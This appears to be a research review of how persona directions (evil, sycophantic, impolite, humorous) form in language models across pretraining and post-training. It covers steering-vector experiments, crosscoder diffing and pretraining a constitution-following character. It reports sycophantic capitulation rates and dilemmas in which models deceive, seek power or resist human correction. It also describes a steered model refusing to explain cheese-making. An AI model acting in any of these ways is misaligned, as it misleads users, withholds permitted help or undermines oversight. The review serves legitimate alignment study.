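| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

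("n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Humour vectors appeared later, first at 21 billion tokens, and their effect stayed weak. It was not consistently significant until 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

Individual cells in this table are unreliable. The sycophancy effect jumps to +42.5 at 415 billion tokens and falls back to +13.6 by 2.97 trillion, which more likely reflects noise from using only 20 test sentences than a real change in the trait. In another of the paper's comparisons, an evil vector from the final checkpoint had an average effect of +11.2 with a standard deviation of 26.5 between answers, so many answers must have changed by far more or far less than the average. The significance tests are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, 47 of the 58 vectors had a significant effect when each was tested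 on the checkpoint it came from, and only about three would be expected to by chance. The early onset of the first three traits is therefore well supported, although the exact figure of 0.22% is uncertain.

She, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a much later onset in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, which traced six emotions through the training of the model CrystalCoder. A vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust took effect even later.

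Some of this gap probably comes from the method. She and colleagues used one fixed steering strength for every checkpoint and didn't scale it to the length of the activations. The best strength differed about threefold between their two model families, possibly because of internal scaling, which they mention but did not investigate. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint lightly on dialogue before testing it. But steering strength can't explain why the anger vector barely aligned with the model's activations before 48% of training. They took that vector from the last token of short scene descriptions, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged over text in which a character was acting. A model might learn to write an angry character long before it learns to sum up a scene as angry.

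Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the traits may have formed before their method could detect them. Their other stated limitations are that they tested few models and traits, used prompts written partly by a language model, relied on a language model as judge, and treated a persona as a single linear direction. They add that the choice of layer and steering strength affects the apparent size of an effect, and that they focus on settings where steering works.

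### How far the directions move

The vectors keep changing after they first appear. The earliest ones have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. This similarity rises mostly early in training. On a two-dimensional map of all the vectors, the evil and impolite vectors move in parallel, and only the sycophancy vector stays near its starting point.

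A cosine of 0.3 understates the match if the vectors are noisy. Suppose two checkpoints share exactly the same true direction, but each estimate adds random error as long as the direction itself. The errors are almost at right angles to each other and to the direction, so the two estimates have a cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5 .$$

Fewer continuations from early checkpoints pass the filter, so their vectors probably contain more of this error. But the reported cosines are raw, so they may also be too high.

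The continuations used to extract the vectors also changed during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model classify the evil continuations by motive, using a scheme from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Harm as a means to an end was common throughout, while harm for pleasure became more frequent early in training. Sycophantic continuations became more direct over time in OLMo-3, but not in Apertus. A later vector can therefore differ from an earlier one because the model represents the same kind of cruelty differently or because it writes about a different kind. Contrastive teacher forcing would distinguish between these two causes.

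### Early vectors in the finished model

To test whether directions that steer their own checkpoint survive later training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from each base checkpoint to the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last row gives the effect of a vector extracted from the instruct model itself.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
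| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (n.s.) | no vector |
| 415 billion | +2.1 | +7.2 | +1.2 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| 5.93 trillion | +8.0 | +9.8 | +6.9 | +1.4 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Instruct model | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The paper's abstract says that persona vectors form within 0.22% of pretraining "and remain effective for steering the fully post-trained instruct models", but among the earliest vectors, this is true only for sycophancy. The first evil vector changed the instruct model's evil score by 0.09 points out of 100. That change is statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered model's evil scores hardly vary, but it is too small for a reader to notice. The impolite vectors had no significant effect until 2.97 trillion tokens into pretraining.

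Later citations have dropped the qualification. For example, the post *synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero* cites the paper as showing that a space of personas is "established early and preserved across all later training stages". The data support the weaker claim that models can write these characters very early, but the directions that work in the finished model take shape over much of pretraining.

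Vectors from the checkpoint at 5.93 trillion tokens, before the mid-training stage that added instruction data, already steer the instruct model about as well as vectors from after that stage. Deliberately added instruction data therefore can't have produced these directions in OLMo-3, though it could have in Qwen. Stray chatbot transcripts on the web remain a possible source in OLMo-3.

The findings replicated only partly in Apertus. Vectors from its final base checkpoint had large effects on its instruct model for sycophancy (+29.8) and impoliteness (+28.7). According to the paper, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruct model, but the appendix shows that even the final evil vector reached only +4.5. Two early ones, from 420 and 840 billion tokens, reached +9.2 and +9.0, but at twice the steering strength. Evil vectors from any point in pretraining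 seem to have little effect on the instruct model, so these results are weak evidence of when the evil direction formed.

### Steering with a cosine of 0.3

An early vector $e$ with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction $f$ can be written as

$$e = 0.3\,f + 0.95\,u,$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $f$. When the researchers push the instruct model by 0.55 of an activation's length along $e$, they also push it by about 0.17 along $f$. If the model's later layers ignore $u$, the early vector works as a weak dose of the final one.

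Weak steering can have much less than a proportional effect. In Nadaf's injection experiment, misalignment rose steeply only above a certain steering strength. A similar threshold would explain why the first evil vector has almost no effect in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct while the final one adds 11 points. It doesn't explain why the first sycophancy vector had two-thirds of the final one's effect. The sycophancy vector stayed closer to its starting point than the other traits' vectors did, so its early versions may contain more of the final direction.

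The remainder $u$ might contribute as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one correct steering vector. For small pushes, adding $v$ to an activation changes the output by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

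$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically however different they look. With $v = (1,0)$ and $v_0 = (0,3)$, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.32 and the same effect. (Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale all vectors to the same length, which would cut the effect of the second to about a third.)

Their algebra is more convincing than their experiments. They extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one from a difference of means and one from principal components. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet they found that both steered about equally well. By their linear account, when the cosine is −0.54, each vector has a sizeable component pointing opposite to the other, and the rest of the vector would have to overcome it by just enough to produce a similar effect. It seems more likely that neither vector changed the scores much in that case.

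The cosine and the transfer effect both generally rise over pretraining, which suggests that training partly preserves persona directions. Neither a low cosine nor successful transfer is enough on its own to establish whether training replaced or preserved a direction.

### Topic or character

An evil Alex steals, lies and kills, so his continuations differ in topic (crime) as well as in character, and the subtraction keeps both differences. A vector that only made the model write about wrongdoing would also raise the evil score, because the judge scores only the text.

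Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls at five OLMo-3 checkpoints. One used random directions of the same length as the real vectors. The other shuffled the labels on the extraction texts, so that each continuation was equally likely to be labeled evil or kind, and recomputed the difference of means. The control vectors had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. For sycophancy, most of the controls slightly lowered the score.

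The random directions show that not every push of this size makes the text nastier. The shuffled vectors are the stricter control, because they are made of real activations from the same texts. But shuffling removes every systematic difference between the two sides. If evil continuations differ from kind ones by a character component $k$ and a topic component $w$, the real vector is $k + w$, and both components cancel when each side gets about half of the evil texts. The control therefore can't show which component caused the steering effect. The researchers also ran the shuffled control only on the checkpoints that supplied the vectors, not on transfer into the instruct model.

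The steered samples in the paper's appendix suggest that both components are present. One sample, at 21 billion tokens, shows a character acting, since the steered model writes that Alex should kill his business competitors and that "he goes and does it anyway". In another sample steered with the evil vector, Alex recommends murder, but an unnamed woman then shoots someone else. The judge scored this sample 90.9 for evil and only 18.8 for coherence.

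The sycophancy samples from 21 billion tokens are more doubtful. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, but in both continuations Alex receives the approval rather than giving it. In one, his clients smile at him and love him, and in the other, people tell him that he has great potential. The judge still scored the two at 79.2 and 77.1. At this stage the vector may represent little more than the theme of praise.

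One dialogue suggests that the evil vector does more than introduce crime as a topic. In it, the steered model has Alex tell his friend Peter to log in to a colleague's computer, and Peter objects that this is insane. Steering applied to every token the model wrote, including Peter's lines, but only Alex turned bad. If the vector only added a crime theme, it wouldn't obviously affect Alex and not Peter. A handful of samples can't settle the matter, but the researchers could test it with a vector made from stories in which a decent character, such as a detective, deals with crimes. If that vector steered as well as the evil vector, the evil vector's effect would come mostly from topic.

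### What each stage of post-training does

The Allen Institute also published OLMo-3-7B after each stage of post-training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could measure the steerability of each checkpoint. They used vectors extracted from that checkpoint and, separately, the vector from the end of pretraining.

| Trait | Vector | After SFT | After DPO | Final instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
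| Evil | from that stage | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Evil | from the final base model | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | from that stage | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Sycophantic | from the final base model | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | from that stage | +2.5 (n.s.) | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Impolite | from the final base model | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | from that stage | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
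| Humorous | from the final base model | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

Seven of the eight rows fall at DPO, several by about half, and the reinforcement learning that follows changes the values less. The exception is the row for the impolite vector taken from each stage. The base model's impolite vector worked well on the SFT model, so the failure of the SFT model's own vector doesn't show that the direction was missing. The researchers applied the base model's vector at a different layer and a higher strength, which may fully explain why it reached +20.0 and the SFT model's own vector only +2.5.

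Comparing vectors from different stages can also mislead because a stage could look less steerable if the model wrote less distinct examples for the extraction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that a vector's steering power tracks how clean the separation is between the two sets of activations used to extract it. The rows for the base model's vector avoid this problem because the vector is the same in every column, and they show the drop at DPO for all four traits.

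Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the drop as suppression, which is accurate relative to the SFT model but not to the base model. With vectors from the same stage, the final instruct model is slightly easier to steer towards evil, sycophancy and humour than the base model. SFT had made steering towards all three much easier, and DPO removed most of that gain.

It is also doubtful that DPO suppressed these characters in particular. Humour fell as sharply as evil, and developers have no obvious reason to train against jokes. The training pairs weren't chosen to discourage evil characters either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 pairs. In nearly half, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. For most of the others,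 GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of models. Training a model to prefer strong answers over weak ones might make it harder to steer in any direction. Steering the model from each training stage with vectors unrelated to character would test this.

Sycophantic behaviour increased from SFT to DPO even as its steerability fell. Blank and colleagues asked the same OLMo-3 models factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The models gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. This is a different test from continuing a story about a flatterer, but it shows that a smaller steering effect doesn't have to mean less of the trait. It could even mean more, because $\Delta$ measures the rise above the unsteered score, and a model that already flatters has less room to rise.

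### Whether the instruct model uses the inherited direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the assistant in a chat model is closer to a configuration of traits formed in pretraining than to something newly built. Transfer supports part of this conclusion, because a direction from the base model still produces the trait in the instruct model, so post-training preserved enough of the later layers' computation for the direction to work. This doesn't show that the instruct model's own activations move along that direction when it plays an evil character without steering.

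Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this distinction with vectors for simple language tasks, such as turning present-tense verbs into past tense. They measured how far a model's activation moved between correct and scrambled examples. The steering vectors that made the model succeed on scrambled examples were 77 times as long as this natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When shrunk to the length of the natural change, the vectors had almost no effect, and neither did copying in the model's real activation at the same layer. The full-length vectors produced the right answers without recreating the state that normally leads to them.

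Shih and colleagues selected one strongly steerable task per model and intervened at a single token, so their ratios needn't apply to personas. Still, adding a vector half as long as the activation at every token is a large change, and it could easily be compared with the natural difference between evil and kind continuations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. However, an activation very close to a natural one would probably have the same effect, which weakens this objection to steering.

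The stage-by-stage figures are weak evidence that the most effective persona directions may have moved during post-training. The evil vector extracted from the final base model had an effect of +16.5 in that model but only +11.3 in the instruct model, where a vector extracted from the instruct model itself reached +19.4. The gap in the instruct model is wider for sycophancy, with +7.1 for the base model's vector and +20.1 for the instruct model's. The instruct model's vectors should have some advantage, since that model wrote the texts used to extract them. But if post-training had left the directions unchanged, the two vectors for each trait should be nearly interchangeable.

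Drake and Eberstadt's prompt-built vector showed that adding a direction can't settle whether the model depends on it. Dependence could be tested in OLMo-3 by deleting the base model's evil direction while the instruct model writes as the evil Alex. If Alex became harmless and the model could still play other characters, the instruct model would be using a direction it inherited from pretraining.

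Even that result would concern a character that developers don't want the assistant to be. Three of the four traits are faults they try to train out, and the fourth is optional. Nobody has yet traced honesty, patience or helpfulness through these checkpoints, and the claim that the assistant is assembled from traits learned in pretraining depends far more on those than on evil.

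## What post-training changes

The steering results for OLMo-3 suggest that post-training changes how the model represents these characters, but they can't show what the change is. Researchers have found more detail by comparing a base model with its instruct version in other ways. They have measured how personas shift each model's answers, looked for features that only one of the two has, and tested how little it takes to make a base model behave like an assistant.

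### How a persona shifts the answer

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou and colleagues tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a short persona statement, such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a situation and two options, A and B. The statements covered 57 attributes, including age, gender, country, religious belief, sleep quality and hobbies. Both models in a pair received the same plain-text prompts, which opened with four worked examples so that the base model could follow the format.

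They measured a model's preference on question $q$ under persona $P$ by its log odds:

$$z(q,P) = \log p(A \mid q,P) - \log p(B \mid q,P).$$

An attribute's effect is the change in $z$ when only that attribute's value changes in the prompt. If the effect is $x$ in the base model and $y$ after training, the gain is the multiplier $g$ that best fits $y \approx g\,x$ across many questions.

Suppose the base model picks A with probability 1/2 for a cautious persona and 2/3 for a risk-taker. The log odds are 0 and $\log 2$, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is 0.69. If the probabilities after training are 1/2 and 4/5, the effect is $\log 4$, or 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the second effect to the first, which is 2.

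Post-training mostly kept the direction of the effects, so a persona that made the base model more likely to choose A usually did the same in the trained model. The average size of the effects changed much more, to between 0.76 and 4.96 times the base level, depending on the pair.

Some attributes departed from the average. In OLMo-3, SFT amplified the effects of attributes in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type (opinions, decisions and social judgements), but the effects of gender shrank for all three types. This may be because the training data discouraged answers based on gender stereotypes, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test the cause.

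Their data also contain some of the better behavioural evidence for inheritance. Scaled by a single multiplier, a base model's persona effects accounted for 62% to 79% of the squared size of its trained version's effects on new questions. When Zhou and colleagues used a different trained model as the predictor, the median was 47%, and the prediction was significantly worse than the base model's in 40 of 42 pairings. The exception was Tülu 3, which accounted for 70% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's effects, compared with 64% for the base model they share. The two post-training recipes must therefore have made some of the same changes.

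### SFT and DPO

Zhou and colleagues had checkpoints from the separate stages of post-training for three model families. They predicted the effects after a stage in two ways, by assuming no change and by multiplying every effect by the same number. The error from using a single multiplier was 63% to 97% of the error from assuming no change at the SFT stage, but only 22% to 31% at the DPO stage.

OLMo-3 gives the clearest contrast between SFT and DPO because the two stages changed its persona effects by similar total amounts. Scaling the effects by a single multiplier removed about 3% of the error at SFT and 73% at DPO. The final stage of training hardly changed the effects.

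Giving each of the 171 combinations its own gain captured only a little of the unevenness of SFT. On 45 new questions, it reduced OLMo-3's typical prediction error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds and left about a third of the squared size of the effects unexplained. Most of what SFT changed must depend on finer details, such as the individual question. Separate gains significantly improved predictions for only two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, after the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the fit and for multiple comparisons.

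During DPO, the average persona effect in OLMo-3 grew by a factor of 1.8, although the model became harder to steer with trait vectors. The two results are compatible because a model can become more confident about everything, which multiplies all persona effects uniformly without any change specific to personas. For example, halving a model's temperature, the number that divides its scores before they become probabilities, doubles every log odds and therefore every persona effect.

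Comparisons with US survey data suggest that confidence accounts for part of the growth. In six of eight comparisons, the model that responded more strongly to personas matched the answers of real demographic groups less closely. Adjusting each model's temperature removed nearly all of this disadvantage. But a general change in confidence can't explain why gender effects shrank in OLMo-3, because it would scale the effects of every attribute alike.

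All these figures describe only the models' answers, so a larger effect could mean either that a persona statement moves the activations further or that later layers respond more strongly to the same movement. The gain also can't represent an effect that post-training creates from nothing, because it multiplies the effect present before post-training, which in that case is zero.

### Features that only the chat model has

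A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models. For text $x$, it approximates the activations of both with the same feature strengths $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

A crosscoder feature appears to exist only in the chat model if its base-model direction is near zero in length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many such features are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. Earlier researchers had taken them to be concepts that chat training introduced.

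The standard crosscoder encourages sparsity by penalising each feature's strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. Suppose both models represent the same concept along a direction of length 1, and its strength on some text is 3. The penalty for one shared feature is $3(1+1)=6$. Splitting the concept into a base-only and a chat-only feature gives the same total, $3(1+0)+3(0+1)=6$, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink the base direction to zero when the base model uses a concept only weakly.

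Minder and colleagues checked each supposedly chat-only feature by finding the scale at which it best fitted the base model's activations, then dividing that scale by the best scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, while a ratio near 1 means both models have the feature. They also trained a second type of crosscoder, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active, so splitting a concept into two features uses up two of the available slots instead of one.

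| Base and chat versions of | Chat-only features, standard crosscoder | False ones | Chat-only features, BatchTopK | False ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |

The 134 features in Gemma are about 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728. This may be an undercount, because BatchTopK favours features shared by both models. For example, it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

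*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoders on ten narrow fine-tunes, including three emergently misaligned Qwen models. BatchTopK found a feature that accounted for the new behaviour in four or five of the ten, depending on its settings. A version that reserves part of the dictionary for unshared features found one in all ten. Minder and colleagues found no exclusive features with BatchTopK in their two narrow comparisons, one of a medical fine-tune and one of extra reinforcement learning on reasoning. Because BatchTopK can miss relevant features, that result is weak evidence that the two fine-tunes created no new ones.

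### What the surviving features respond to

Many of Gemma's chat-only features concern an assistant's work. Several respond to requests the model should refuse, and separate ones cover harmful instructions, stereotypes and the point just after a refusal. Others respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for something the model can't know. There are also features for summaries, rewriting, jokes and the requested length of an answer.

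One feature, closer to what people usually mean by a persona, activates on questions about the model's own experiences, feelings and preferences. Its activation was 57.1 for a question about when Gemma was scared and 15.7 for one about when people are scared.

The evidence that this feature is new is weaker than for most of the others. In the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder could reconstruct, the feature appeared at 43% of its scale in the chat model. Minder and colleagues count a feature as genuinely chat-specific only if this figure is below 50%, and this one ranked 131st of the 134 for chat-specificity. The feature for having just refused scored 6%. Gemma's base model may therefore already have had much of what it needs to recognise a personal question, but less of what it needs to register that the assistant has refused one.

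At least some of the features affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request feature to the chat model's activations, its response began with a refusal to explain how to make cheese, on the grounds that this requires special knowledge and safety precautions. Adding the stereotype feature produced a warning about harmful stereotypes instead. Both responses then discussed cheese-making.

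For a broader test, they took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did, so any list of new features from this method is incomplete.

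Much of the difference between the base and chat models appears at the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features. OpenAI's assistant feature in GPT-4o is also most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model has had little or no training on such markers, so post-training has to teach it what they mean, even if the character they introduce existed before post-training.

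Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. The standard crosscoder's results suggest that the second case is common. In 109 pairs, a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9), and in about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts.

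Some features may also be specific to one company's assistant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a "ChatGPT identity" feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that responds most strongly to text about OpenAI. It compares separately developed models, so the feature could have come from either pretraining text about ChatGPT or post-training.

### An assistant from a base model

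If post-training mainly selects an existing character, a small intervention might make a base model behave like the assistant. In *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, Eriskii left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained one vector for each of its 36 layers, a total of about 92,000 numbers compared with the model's four billion. The training resembled SFT, since it adjusted the vectors to make sample conversations more probable. A larger version had three vectors per layer and 276,000 numbers.

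With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions and consistently called itself an AI assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its conversations on 25 tasks for instruction-following, helpfulness, coherence and ending its turns properly. The best vectors approached the instruct model's score, and three vectors per layer scored half a point higher than a single vector. The model's main weakness was that it didn't reliably end its turns. After training on 1,250 conversations, it typically managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages as well.

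Eriskii advises taking the scores with "a small grain of salt". In use, the run with 1,250 conversations seemed better than one with 100, but the scores didn't reflect this. More data didn't always help, since the vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at ending turns. One possible reason is that the training also rewarded predicting the user's messages, which may have used up much of the vectors' limited capacity. Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish.

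Eriskii concludes that base models already contain the representations an assistant needs, and that post-training may mostly select and reinforce them. The 92,000 trained values support this because they are too few to store the knowledge and language skills in the answers. The vectors were also short, starting at a length of about 0.5 in the early layers, compared with 400 to 1,000 for the activations in most layers, so Shih and colleagues' objection to oversized steering vectors is weaker here. But optimisation can find the directions to which a model is most sensitive, so even a short vector may have a large effect, especially when every layer receives one.

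A small set of vectors can also teach a model a task it is unlikely to have learned from ordinary text. *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes training about 295,000 parameters in the same way to turn Qwen3-8B into an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations inserted into its prompt. The results were much better than the author had expected from so few parameters. Human writing contains no examples of this task, so the vectors must have combined abilities the model already had into a new behaviour. Eriskii's vectors could likewise have assembled an assistant from a general ability to answer questions, a polite style and some knowledge about AI, even if the base model had no single character that combined them.

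This makes optimised vectors weaker evidence of an existing persona than vectors computed from activations. A difference of means at least reflects how a model's activations vary between two sets of text. Optimisation can produce any direction that makes the training text more probable, including one along which the base model's activations do not normally vary. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering (2024)* avoided this problem by computing vectors from instruct models, and found that these vectors also improved instruction-following in base models. But because instruct models are post-trained, this result raises the same question as the base-model experiments with the Assistant Axis.

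A useful control would train equally small vectors to produce a speaker with arbitrary habits that no pretraining text describes. If that speaker required far more data or many more parameters than the assistant, the base model had probably already learned part of what the assistant requires. Repeating the experiment with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would show whether that earlier learning depends on chatbot transcripts or instruction data in pretraining.

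### Emotions before and after post-training

Post-training could also change where a model's activations usually lie without changing its directions. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, looked for both kinds of change in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran the same 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions through all six models. For each emotion, Hollowell took the difference between the mean activation for its stories and the mean for the whole set, then removed components that were also prominent in neutral dialogue.

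The relations among the emotion vectors barely changed. In all six models, the first principal component separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness rose by an average of 0.056 with instruction tuning, while the second component's correlation with ratings of arousal (how intense or energetic an emotion is) fell by 0.083. Both changes were smaller than 0.15, the threshold Hollowell had set in advance for a notable difference, though a later analysis suggested they were real.

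Hollowell compared the models' usual state by applying one fixed set of emotion vectors to both versions of each model as they processed 500 neutral dialogues. The two versions' average readings correlated at more than 0.996 at every size, but much of this agreement came from each model's average activation. After Hollowell subtracted that average, the correlation was 0.83 for the 2B model, −0.12 for the 9B model and 0.95 for the 27B model. A shared component may have similarly inflated the match between Lu and colleagues' role vectors.

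In the 27B model, tuning lowered the readings for guilt, remorse, regret and nostalgia most, and raised those for resigned, docile, patient and anxious. This pattern of shifts correlated at only 0.23 and 0.17 with those in the two smaller models, so it isn't a general effect of making a model into an assistant.

The changes in how emotions relate to one another were more consistent. Hollowell measured how far each emotion moved on a map of the first two components. At every model size, "regretful" and "guilty" were among the six that moved furthest, and the full rankings for the 2B and 27B models correlated at 0.81. Hollowell couldn't explain why some emotions move more than others. One test found no detectable tendency for self-conscious moral emotions, such as guilt and shame, to move more, but it included only seven of them.

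Post-training can reorganise representations more in other models. *Whether, Not Which (2026)* measured grouping with a silhouette score, which is higher when items in a group lie closer to one another than to the nearest other group. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for grouping texts by emotion rose from 0.044 in the base version to 0.091 in the instruct version, while the score for grouping them by the test set they came from fell from 0.117 to 0.066. The paper concludes that tuning taught the model to organise emotions it could already detect. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the emotion score fell from 0.089 to 0.038, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model family.

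### Strength, position, associations and new features

"Post-training changes the persona" can mean at least four things. To separate them, write a model's activation on text $x$ as

$$h(x) = \mu + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how far the feature's strength on this text lies above or below its average.

| Change | In the formula | Example |
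|---|---|---|
| Strength | The directions stay the same, but movement along them is larger or has more effect on the output | DPO multiplies persona effects by roughly the same number |
| Default position | $\mu$ moves along an existing direction | Guilt readings fall on neutral text in Gemma 2 27B |
| Associations | A feature becomes active on different texts, or alongside different features | The same direction is active in different contexts in Gemma's base and chat models |
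| New features | The chat model has a direction $d_j$ with no counterpart in the base model | Possibly Gemma's feature for having just refused |

The first three changes can happen using only directions inherited from the base model, so they fit easily with the persona selection model. They can still produce a very different character. For example, if a base model represents both deference and talk about AI but rarely activates them together, post-training could link the two and make the combination the default. The resulting assistant would not have existed as a character in the base model, even though post-training added no new directions.

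Evidence of one change is often mistaken for evidence of another. Gemma's base model already separates assistant-like text from a bard's, so post-training may have changed only the model's default position, moving it to one end of the Assistant Axis. The gender result in OLMo-3 probably reflects a change in associations, but Zhou and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so the result could also come from later layers responding less to the same activations.

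New associations and new features are the hardest to tell apart. For Gemma's feature about personal questions, a researcher could search a large body of text for passages that move the base model's activations along the same direction. If such passages turned up, perhaps in interviews, diaries or stories about robots, post-training would have connected an existing feature to the assistant. Otherwise the feature would more likely be new, though no search can cover every possible text.

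## Changing the pretraining data to change the persona

Comparing a base model with its instruct version can show that a persona direction existed before post-training, but not which text produced it. To find that out, researchers have to change the pretraining data and train new models from scratch. This is expensive, so the models are small by current standards. Of the two groups that have tried it, one wrote a new character into the pretraining text, and the other changed how the text portrays AI systems.

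### A character written into the corpus

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues started with 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the data collection used for OLMo-3. They used a classifier to find harmful documents and added an equal amount of harmless text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then wrote a short first-person comment on each of these 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. In each comment, the model judges the text against a constitution and cites any relevant articles by number.

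Each comment averages 53 tokens and interrupts its document at a random point. Before it comes the same marker that later opens the assistant's turn in chat training. The model trains on documents and comments together, minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $M$ is the set of positions that hold a marker. Because the sum leaves the markers out, the model learns what this speaker says after a marker but doesn't learn to produce the marker itself. The comments make up only about 0.55% of the training tokens.

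Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on all 500 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. The standard version was trained without comments, the early version with comments throughout pretraining, and the late version with comments only in the final stage. The early and late versions were trained on the same tokens, so they differ only in timing. They also trained one version without the harmful documents and one on the comments twice.

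All versions then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same 300,000 conversations, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Qwen was given the same constitution when it wrote the assistant's answers, so the standard model also learned about the constitution, but only in post-training.

The early 3-billion-parameter model chose the answer that complied with the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the standard model. In moral dilemmas that the training data did not target, it chose risky options, such as deceiving people or seeking power, 18.2 percentage points less often. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the standard model preferred learning and creativity. The standard model did better in one category, as it was the least likely to resist correction by humans.

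The late version did no better than the standard model on the dilemmas and had much the same values, though it resisted jailbreaks better than the early version. At 1.7 billion parameters, the early version still followed the constitution better (37% against 26%), but its advantage on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points and it had the usual values. The larger effects therefore appeared at only one model size, and the reported uncertainty doesn't cover variation between training runs.

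### How the character reaches the assistant

Before fine-tuning, the early and standard models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, which is not a significant difference, and were only 2.8 points apart on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training is needed to turn the values into behaviour. The test format may also explain the result, because the questions were plain text, whereas the comments in pretraining always followed the assistant marker. The models may therefore not have been answering as the assistant. In either case, a base model can have learned something that shapes the later assistant but doesn't appear in an ordinary test.

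The kind of post-training also matters. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the same prompts but kept the original datasets' answers, the early model lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. In their account, post-training has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining, which they call persona binding, and it does so more reliably when the assistant's answers resemble that character's comments.

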